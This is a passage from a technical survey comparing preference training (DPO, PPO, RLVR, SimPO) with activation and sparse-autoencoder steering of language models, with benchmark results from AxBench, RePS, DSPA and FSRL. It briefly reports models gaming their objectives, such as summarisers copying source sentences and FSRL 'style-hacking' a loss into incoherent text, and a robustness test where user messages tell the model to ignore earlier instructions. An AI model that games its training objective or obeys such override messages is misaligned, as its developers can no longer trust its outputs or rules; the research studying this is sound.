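Optimisation may also produce behaviour the developer did not anticipate. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise text, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping irrelevant openings. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers discovered the copying by examining the summaries.

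Training can also make the internal change depend on the input. A LoRA update of rank 1 shows how. A is then a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b, so the update adds

(a · x) b

to the layer's output. This resembles a steering vector b whose strength, a · x, varies from token to token. The optimiser learns both the direction and the rule for how strongly to apply it. The strength can be large on one input, zero on another and negative on a third. At higher ranks, the update combines several such directions, and it can do so in every layer.

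Ordinary SAE steering has no such rule. Adding a feature's direction changes the activations by the same amount at every token, and fixing the feature's level changes them by whatever amount is needed to reach that level. Later layers may still respond to the same change differently on different inputs, and a developer can write a rule for when to switch steering on. But in the Eiffel Tower experiment, no single steering strength suited two different questions. Training could in principle teach a model to handle the two questions differently if the data included enough examples of each kind.

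### Does DPO match online reinforcement learning?

In 2023, DPO looked simpler than RLHF and no worse in quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had been trained on, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for RLHF.

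But the PPO models in these tests may have been weak. In the same human evaluation, a model with only supervised fine-tuning won 43% of its comparisons with the PPO model, so PPO had not added much. For dialogue, the researchers used an existing PPO model and found no prompt or sampling setting that made it outperform Pythia-2.8B, which had no fine-tuning.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed that PPO's results depend heavily on its set-up. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama to solve programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% when they rescaled the rewards within each batch, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model.

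With these improvements, PPO beat DPO on every task tested. The gap was modest on general dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On a safety dataset, 99.5% of the PPO model's responses were safe, compared with 95.8% of the DPO model's, and the PPO model's responses were also more helpful. The gap was largest on CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems. PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero, and the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

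Part of the explanation is that some responses are missing from the preference data. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B has a probability of zero, no matter how the rest is divided between A and C. A model that writes C 90% of the time and A the other 10% therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF rules this model out because it applies an infinite penalty for writing a response that the reference model never writes.

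DPO and RLHF have the same ideal model in the derivation, but their results can differ in practice because the DPO loss only constrains the responses in the data, while RLHF applies the penalty to whatever the model writes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) traces the practical differences to the derivation's last step, which replaces the formula for the ideal model with an arbitrary trainable model. The example is extreme, since a real language model gives almost every response some small probability. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was absent from the data.

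If missing responses are the problem, DPO should improve when it trains on pairs made from the model's own recent responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept the DPO loss and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses, from never (offline DPO) to after every training step (online DPO). They compared both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer variant of PPO that has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

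| Method | Updates to the copy that writes responses | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both were well ahead of offline DPO. Updating the copy every 10 steps gave most of the gain. The loss therefore mattered much less than the source of the responses. The instruction results may be somewhat inflated, because the models learned to write longer responses, which the reward model scored higher, although AlpacaEval corrects for length. All the results also come from a single starting model.

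The two studies do not fully agree. Xu and colleagues also tried an iterative form of DPO, which periodically collects new responses from the model. It matched PPO's safety rate on their safety test, but not its helpfulness. On CodeContests it reached only 3.2%, even though the test cases provided almost perfect feedback. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the responses much more often and worked on different tasks. Either difference could explain why DPO did better in their study.

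Online DPO also loses much of the original method's simplicity, because new responses have to be scored during training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for general instructions and an automatic checker for maths. Offline DPO, which needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, took the least compute of the versions they tested but also performed worst. A steering method that matches offline DPO may therefore still fall short of the best preference training.

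### Post-training in 2026

Developers now often use these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, describes SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The rest of the objective can stay the same. *DéjàQ* (2026) presents the RLVR objective as the RLHF objective, including the penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *PaperGym* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train models to reason.

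The stages improve different abilities. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after RLVR. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6 with DPO, then rose to 89.0 with RLVR. Its score on a measure of general chat quality rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 with RLVR.

Much of the "human feedback" now comes from other models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data include 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. For open-ended tasks, developers can also give a judge model a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and combine the model's verdicts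 into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends reinforcement learning beyond checkable answers but makes it depend heavily on the judge. A program can check whether a response stays under 50 words, but developers still need preference pairs or a judge to train a model to use a warmer tone.

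## Which method best makes a model express a chosen concept?

Prompting has been the best way to make a model express a chosen concept in almost every direct comparison. On AxBench, the main benchmark, fine-tuning came second and SAE steering was far behind. Later studies have narrowed the gap, but they changed the concepts or replaced the SAE features with trained vectors, so their scores may not be directly comparable with AxBench's.

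### How AxBench works

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They compiled four lists of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each model. The concepts are labels of SAE features from Gemma Scope, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

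Each concept had 144 training examples. In 72, GPT-4o-mini answered an ordinary instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other 72 were Gemma's answers to other instructions, with no concept added. The fine-tuning methods used only the first 72.

The researchers tested each model on 10 new instructions per concept and cut its responses off at 128 tokens. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

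GPT-4o-mini also rated the responses for concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so any zero makes it zero. A response rated 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, a little below its ordinary average of 1.67.

In one of the paper's examples, the 9-billion-parameter model had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With a prompt, the model compared natural selection to an artist patiently chiselling a sculpture, then explained how birds' beaks evolve. The judge gave it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. With SAE steering, the model said natural selection had been "a resounding success" and praised the participants' enthusiasm, as if it were an event. It received 1, 1 and 2 on the same criteria, for an overall score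 of 1.2.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a detailed prompt for each concept, sometimes with worked examples, and was allowed to instruct Gemma to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place.

### Steering vectors that learn from examples

AxBench also includes methods that edit activations, as SAE steering does, but learn the edit from the labelled examples.

Difference-in-means is the simplest method and doesn't use an optimiser. It subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, then adds a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations.

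Wu, Arora and colleagues' ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) also adds one vector, but an optimiser adjusts that vector to make the example responses more likely. During training, the strength of the addition depends on how closely the text's activations align with the vector, so the same vector must both detect the concept and produce it.

LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) makes a more flexible edit. It changes an activation h to

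h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors, and Rh is the activation's current level along each one. The formula replaces those levels with new ones, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training sets R, W and b. Because the new levels depend on h, the edit varies with the input, as a LoRA update does. LoReFT edits activations at several layers, but only for prompt tokens. AxBench classifies it as fine-tuning, although the model's weights stay fixed.

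### The original ranking

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full SFT | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE steering | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Each model's column shows the average of its scores at the two layers. The SFT result covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so its rank is less certain than those of the other methods.

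Prompting leads overall because of its results on the larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it tied with LoReFT, and full SFT was close behind. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting's score rose by half, while the trained methods' scores hardly changed and LoRA's fell slightly. Larger models are usually better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting. LoRA's decline is harder to explain, but the training settings may have suited the larger model less well.

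SAE steering lost to prompting on about 94% of concepts, counting ties as half a loss. Four other ways of finding a steering vector, including one that trained a vector directly on the example responses, did worse, scoring between 0.026 and 0.127.

AxBench's original comparison ranks SAE steering against fine-tuning a model to imitate examples. It doesn't include RLHF or DPO, so its results don't directly show how steering compares with training on preferences.

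### Are the labels to blame?

AxBench took its concepts from SAE labels, so every concept had a feature assigned to it in advance. This can hurt SAE steering, even though it seems to favor it, because the labels can be wrong. If a feature is labeled "rental services" but really promotes words about cars, SAE steering will produce cars and score zero for the concept. The other methods instead use examples or a prompt that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so a mismatch between the label and the feature doesn't lower their scores.

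Wu, Arora and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation. They note that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they think better labels might improve the scores.

They also tried ignoring the labels and choosing, for each concept, the dictionary feature whose level best separated the training examples with the concept from those without it. These features were much better at detection. Given one passage with the concept and one without, they scored the right passage higher about 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for the originally assigned features. Many of the original labels were evidently poor descriptions. But the new features steered no better, with an average score of 0.157 compared with 0.165 for the original ones.

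*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar problem across several steering methods and tasks. The features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not reliably the best for steering towards it. One suggested remedy draws on feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a trained detector for the concept steered about equally well, so including them might work better than relying on correlation scores alone.

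Choosing features by their effect on the output works better. Arad and colleagues reached 0.470 at layer 31 by filtering features on their output scores. This is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401 at the same layer and lower than LoRA's 0.580, but it covers fewer concepts.

### Relabelling features from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen made the most direct reply to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled features with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports. Their method has four steps:

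1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If the share is above a threshold, count the feature as predicting the tag.
2. Compare these predictions with the real tags using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the predicted posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature finds). An adjustment makes rare and common tags comparable and penalises false alarms heavily.
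3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the results using AxBench's method. On several forums, SAE steering scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench. It still scored lower than prompting.

This is good evidence that an SAE contains features that steer well, but much weaker evidence that SAE steering is as good as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used a different list of concepts, instead of training LoRA on their new ones. The concepts that passed their filters are mostly short, familiar topics, such as China, dinosaurs, alcohol and Formula 1. AxBench's lists include vaguer ones, like the "nature and condition of entities" above, which even a person might struggle to work into an answer.

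Prompting also improved clearly when Jørgensen and Hansen switched from the old labels to the new ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. They think the model may have understood the simpler labels better. If so, LoRA would probably have improved with the new labels too. LoRA was also a fairly weak baseline, since LoReFT had scored about 0.77 on the same model.

Jørgensen and Hansen have evidence against the suggestion that the judge merely found the new labels easier to recognise. On the concept rating alone, prompting scored much higher than SAE steering with the old labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new ones. An easier label should help both methods, so the narrowing suggests that the new labels describe what the features produce. Most of the remaining gap between the two methods must therefore come from relevance and fluency. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen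 turned up the China feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, and therefore 0 overall.

Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling method improves steering partly by finding better features and partly by describing them better. In one test, they kept the features the method had picked but restored the old labels. These features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter.

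This may explain why the search in AxBench failed. Both teams looked for features that detect a concept, but AxBench needed one for each of 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and discard the rest. Their selection is reasonable for testing whether SAEs contain usable features, but a developer who needs one particular concept may find that no feature for it was kept.

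Their method also did not transfer easily to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with a different collection of SAEs.

### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

Jørgensen and Hansen give another reason for AxBench's low SAE scores. They write that AxBench used the same steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each feature.

AxBench contradicts this. Wu, Arora and colleagues state that they chose each method's best strength separately for every concept. They also multiplied that strength by the feature's highest recorded activation, so features with the same nominal strength were still steered by different amounts. An appendix mentions a single constant strength, but only for tuning training settings such as the learning rate. This tuning did not affect the SAEs, which they did not train.

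Jørgensen and Hansen chose strengths more carefully than AxBench, which picked each one on the basis of five responses. They generated 20 responses at each strength and repeatedly split them, using 15 to choose the strength and five to score it. With a noisy judge, a choice based on five responses will sometimes be wrong, which would lower the score a little.

But this probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their old labels, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low ones. The type of edit is also unlikely to explain the improvement. They fixed each feature's level, as Anthropic had done, but when AxBench tried this method, it averaged only 0.088, about half the score for adding the feature's direction.

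### What a better-trained vector can do

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier AxBench paper, introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering). RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. In one pair, the concept is biochemical compounds and the question is "What is a fixed asset in finance?" The preferred response compares the asset to a protein, and the other gives an ordinary definition.

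RePS trains the vector in both directions. When the program adds the vector, the response with the concept should become more likely than the ordinary one. When the program instead removes the vector's direction from the activations, the ordinary response should become more likely. For the first direction, the loss is −log σ(Δ), with

Δ = (β/n_c) log P(y_c) − (1/n) log P(y)

where y_c is the response with the concept, y is the ordinary response, n_c and n are their lengths in tokens, and both probabilities come from the steered model. The weight β is the difference between the log-probabilities that the unsteered model gives to y and y_c, or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. A response that the unsteered model finds very unlikely therefore gets more weight.

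Unlike DPO's, the loss has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that such a penalty hinders this kind of steering, because a normal model would almost never bring biochemistry into an answer about accounting. An earlier method, BiPO, trains steering vectors with a reference model and scored only about 0.2 in their tests.

The RePS paper reports tests of the method on the original AxBench concepts, and on two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, with 100 concepts. The table averages each smaller model's scores across its two layers.

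| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| One vector, trained to imitate examples | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| One vector, trained with RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On the smallest model, LoRA with RePS beat prompting. On the other three, prompting scored much higher, and the best vector reached about 70% to 83% of prompting's score. The larger models' scores are not directly comparable with the others, because the larger models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128, and longer limits generally raised scores.

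A single trained vector also beat LoRA on every model except the smallest. This is activation editing's best result against fine-tuning on this benchmark, but Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that LoRA might have done better with a more thorough search for training settings.

The preference loss accounts for only part of the progress. On the 12-billion-parameter model, it raised the vector's score from 1.219 to 1.230. Repeated runs of the same set-up could differ by up to 0.05, so that gain may be noise. Other training changes had a much larger effect. In AxBench, a vector trained to imitate the examples scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The same kind of vector scored 0.788 in the later study, which tuned the settings more extensively and trained the vector at randomly varied strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that varying the strength made training much more reliable.

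RePS does not use SAE features, so its results don't strengthen the case for SAE steering, but they help locate its weakness. SAE steering and a RePS vector make essentially the same edit, adding a multiple of one direction at one layer. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE direction scored 0.191 and the RePS direction 0.892. Adding one vector can evidently do much more than AxBench's SAE results suggested, if the vector points the right way. An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, whereas RePS trains them to change the model's output, which is what the benchmark measures.

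### How reliable is the judge?

All of these scores depend on a language model's ratings, and some of the ratings are clearly wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled as ornithology and asked the model for the history of Walt Disney. It described him as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the rating model gave the answer 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and when a "cavalry" feature added a horse to a sentence about a chicken.

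Mistakes like these may hurt SAE steering more than prompting, because steering with a feature often makes the model write about something related to the feature's label, whereas a prompted model can name the concept outright. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with Danish bachelor's students, who rated some responses more generously than the judge. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured either method, but the trial was too small to rule out a bias.

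The relevance rating is also lenient, because under its instructions the judge checks only whether the response is on the same topic as the question, not whether it is correct or useful. When Jørgensen and Hansen asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, a dinosaur feature made the model suggest "Jurassic Jigs" and "Mesozoic Mayhem", and the judge gave this full marks for relevance. A response can therefore score high on AxBench without satisfying the person who asked.

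The length of a response may also affect its rating. Wu, Yu and colleagues got high scores when they trained vectors on examples without the end-of-response marker, and they suspected that this was because the judge rated longer answers higher. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses and later helped to judge the results. If it gives higher ratings to text in its own style, the fine-tuned models would benefit most, because they were trained to imitate that text, but nobody in these studies measured this.

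Another flaw in AxBench probably puts the trained methods at a disadvantage. For a mathematical concept, the training instructions came from a set of school maths problems, but the test instructions were general. The trained methods therefore had to apply the concept to a new kind of question, while prompting avoided this mismatch because it involved no training. Wu, Yu and colleagues corrected the flaw for the two larger models, and prompting still performed best.

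These problems make small differences, such as the one between LoReFT and full SFT on the smaller model, hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.165 and 0.894.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because prompting benefits from the model's training to follow instructions, whereas SAE steering pushes the model into states that may never have occurred in training. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and therefore consider it less useful in production.

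Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A researcher checking a feature's label needs to know whether the feature produces the concept, so prompting is mostly irrelevant. But a developer choosing a method has no reason to discount the advantage prompting gets from instruction training, since someone else has already done that training and the developer only has to write a sentence to use it.

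However, AxBench's task suits prompting well, because each concept is already a short description in words that can be put directly in the prompt. Prompting may have less of an advantage when a behaviour is hard to describe, or when someone is trying to persuade the model to stop it.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the second case by comparing two ways to make models avoid a concept: a prompt that forbade it and a RePS vector at negative strength. In ordinary use, the prompt worked better on all four models. They then tested 20 simple rules, such as avoiding emojis, while the user's message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. Larger models were easier to persuade to ignore their earlier instructions, presumably because they also follow a user's instructions better.

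The user cannot cancel the steering vector as they might cancel a written instruction, because the vector is not part of the text. It was effective at stopping the model from using a particular language, emojis or exclamation marks, but less effective for the passive voice and the past tense. Wu, Yu and colleagues used only trained vectors in these tests, so it is unclear whether SAE features would work as well.

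## Can steering replace preference training?

A developer who wants a model to mention dinosaurs can look for a dinosaur feature. Preference training usually aims to improve the model's responses in general, and what makes a response better depends on the prompt. Someone debugging a program wants a short, exact answer, but a child asking for a bedtime story does not. No single feature is likely to cover both cases, so steering requires choosing several features and deciding when to adjust each one.

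Researchers have used preference pairs to learn how to steer sparse-autoencoder features. DSPA picks features to suit the prompt, FSRL trains a small network to adjust them, and YaPO learns one fixed set of adjustments. Only the DSPA study ran DPO as a baseline, and none of the three ran RLHF.

### DSPA: choosing features to suit the prompt

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, use two SAEs on the same model. One describes the prompt at an early layer, and the other edits the response at a later layer. Before any steering, they build a table that links prompt features to response features:

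1. For every preference pair, measure the share of tokens in each response on which a response feature fires, and subtract the rejected response's share from the chosen one's.
2. For every prompt feature, find the prompts on which it fires unusually often.
3. Add up the differences from those prompts and divide by the total number of pairs.

Suppose that on coding prompts, a feature for filler phrases fires on 1% of the tokens in chosen responses and 4% in rejected ones. Its entry for coding prompts is then negative, which counts towards turning the feature down on later coding prompts. Building the table requires only averaging, with no optimiser and no change to the model's weights, although Wedgwood and colleagues first fine-tuned the SAEs on dialogue data.

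While the model runs, DSPA takes the 32 prompt features that are active on the largest share of the prompt, adds up their rows of the table, and picks the 16 response features with the lowest totals. At each token, it lowers any of the 16 that are active by 20% of the strongest feature's level, stopping at zero. If the strongest feature is at 50, one of the 16 at 30 drops to 20, and one at 4 drops to 0. DSPA can also turn features up, but this gave less consistent results, so the main experiments only turned them down.

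Wedgwood and colleagues tested DSPA on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, all of which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on dialogues. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with AI-generated ratings. MT-Bench uses a judge model to score conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives a win rate against another model's answers.

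| Method | Gemma 2B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Gemma 9B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Qwen 8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 17.5 | 4.39 | 21.1 | 4.12 | 13.5 |
| Prompt | 3.84 | 15.3 | 4.60 | 22.5 | 3.88 | 11.7 |
| Fixed SAE features | 3.49 | 9.3 | 4.33 | 13.6 | 3.24 | 8.6 |
| Fixed dense direction | 4.32 | 16.9 | 4.36 | 18.9 | 4.48 | 13.0 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 19.3 | 5.02 | 20.0 | 4.86 | 17.8 |
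| DPO | 4.36 | 15.8 | 5.05 | 17.4 | 5.52 | 24.6 |

DSPA matched DPO on MT-Bench for both Gemma models and beat it on AlpacaEval. But DPO lowered both models' AlpacaEval scores, so those runs were probably poor examples of DPO. Wedgwood and colleagues say they tuned DPO only a little and that it might do better with more effort.

The Qwen result is more informative because DPO clearly worked there. DSPA achieved about half of DPO's improvement on MT-Bench and about 40% of its improvement on AlpacaEval. But the DPO run took nearly 12 hours on four GPUs, while building DSPA's table took about a fifteenth of that time on one.

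With only 250 preference pairs, DPO lost its lead on Qwen, where its MT-Bench score fell to 4.34 while DSPA scored 4.69. But RAHF, a two-stage fine-tuning method, had the highest AlpacaEval score on all three models, including 23.5 on Qwen compared with DSPA's 18.2.

Wedgwood and colleagues argue that DSPA works because it chooses features for each prompt, noting that a fixed set of SAE features made all three models worse. That baseline used a different strength setting, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing features for each prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, every feature that DSPA turned down on the opening questions of MT-Bench came from a single list of 50, so some of its advantage may come from leaving inactive features alone rather than from matching features to prompts.

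### SimPO and a trained adapter

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. For a prompt q with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−log σ((β/n_w) log π(y_w|q) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l|q) − γ)

where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. Dividing by length gives the average log-probability per token, so a long response does not score badly just because it has more tokens. The constant γ sets how far ahead the chosen response should be.

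Suppose β = 10, γ = 5, and the average log-probability is −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one. The model already favours the chosen response, but the expression inside σ is 10 × 0.2 − 5 = −3, so the loss is still high, at about 3.05. If training moves the averages to −0.7 and −1.4, the expression becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so SimPO relies on a low learning rate, which means small changes to the weights, to limit drift.

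In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) use the SimPO loss to train a network that steers SAE features. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), although SimPO, like DPO, is a classification loss and involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

The network, called an adapter, takes the activation x at one layer and computes an adjustment for every feature in the dictionary. For feature i, it computes u = aᵢ · x + bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are learned. If u lies between −τᵢ and τᵢ, where τᵢ is a learned threshold, the adapter does not change the feature. Otherwise, it moves the feature up or down by |u| − τᵢ. Feature levels cannot fall below zero. The rest of the edit works as in ordinary SAE steering.

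The optimiser trains only the adapter, with an extra penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero. On average, the adapter adjusted 95 features per token in Gemma 2 2B and 58 in Gemma 2 9B. It has a separate weight for every combination of a feature and a number in the activation, or about 150 million weights for Gemma 2 2B, though Ferrao and colleagues describe it as lightweight.

They trained on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller model with SimPO and used an existing SimPO checkpoint for the larger one.

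| Model | Version | SimPO loss | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 4.4% | – |
| | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 77.8% | – |
| | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Steering features at a single layer achieved almost as low a loss as training every weight of the smaller model, and a lower loss than the larger model's checkpoint, but it failed when judged by the text the models wrote. When asked which famous actors had started on Broadway, a steered model ran its words together without spaces, broke off into fragments and mixed in East Asian characters.

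The loss could fall while the writing got worse because SimPO, like offline DPO, scores only the responses in the dataset, not what the model writes. Ferrao and colleagues suspect SimPO pushed some features to extreme levels, and they suggest a KL penalty like RLHF's might have prevented this. Lowering the learning rate did not help much.

The larger model's checkpoint shows that full SimPO training need not damage mathematical ability. The smaller model's fine-tuned version lost most of that ability, so it is a weak baseline. Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a way to study preference training, not as an alternative to it.

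### Which features does preference training use?

Unlike full fine-tuning, an FSRL adapter must act through labelled features, so researchers can see which features it adjusts. Ferrao and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to sort the features by their labels. "Alignment" features concerned subjects such as ethics, honesty and refusal, while "style" features concerned punctuation, lists, headings, length and tone.

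Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the adapter's adjustments to one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, removing the style adjustments raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment adjustments raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the alignment adjustments. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. The adapter seems to have lowered the loss largely by changing how the model presents its answers, which the researchers call "style-hacking".

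With newly trained adapters that could not adjust the style features, the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 0.2% to 5.6%, so the style adjustments had caused some of the damage. But the original model's win rate was 34.7%, so other adjustments must have been harmful too.

This is good evidence about how FSRL lowers the loss, but weaker evidence about preference training in general. The adapter's output was mostly unusable, and a model that stayed coherent might have lowered the loss in a different way. The sorting also depended on automatic labels, and in most checks the DeepSeek model's decisions agreed only moderately with a person's.

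DSPA offers a partial check, since its models stayed coherent. Wedgwood and colleagues had a GPT model sort two groups of response features in Gemma 2 9B by the kind of language involved: the 50 that DSPA's table ranked highest for turning down and the 50 it ranked highest for turning up. The GPT model classed 34 of the first group and 28 of the second as discourse features, which manage the flow of a conversation, compared with 15 in a random sample of 50. Only 5 of the first group and 7 of the second concerned a topic, compared with 18 in the random sample. The feature ranked highest for turning down fired on filler phrases that smooth a conversation or ask for clarification.

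In both studies, style mattered more than subject matter, but FSRL relied heavily on formatting, while DSPA found few formatting features. Both used versions of UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated ratings, so the emphasis on style may partly reflect how the AI models rated responses. When Wedgwood and colleagues built DSPA's table from two other preference datasets, PRISM and LMSYS Chatbot Arena, steering worked about as well, but they did not report whether the favoured features were the same.

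### Learning one vector from preferences

BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation) trains a single steering vector on preference pairs. Its loss resembles DPO's, except that the optimiser changes a vector v instead of the model's weights:

−log σ(dβ[R(y_w) − R(y_l)])

Here R(y) is the log-ratio of response y, with the unsteered model as the reference. For each batch, the program sets d to 1 or −1 at random and adds d × v to the activations. As in RePS, the steered model is trained in both directions, to favour the chosen response when d is 1 and the rejected one when d is −1.

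*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same loss as BiPO to SAE features. It learns one adjustment for each feature, adds it to the feature's level, sets any negative result to zero, and decodes the levels back into an activation. The paper describes the method as reference-free, but the loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one, so the unsteered model acts as a reference, as in BiPO.

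For Gemma 2 2B, YaPO trains about 65,000 parameters and BiPO trains 2,304. YaPO doesn't let feature activations go below zero, so its edit depends somewhat on the text. Lowering a feature affects only the tokens where that feature is active.

Bounhar and colleagues tested both methods on cultural knowledge. They wrote questions about everyday customs in 15 countries or regions, covering English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, and got the answers from Google's Gemini. One version of each question named the user's country, and the other left the model to infer it from dialect and context. The researchers trained separate vectors for each country, so steering gave the model a strong clue about which country was meant.

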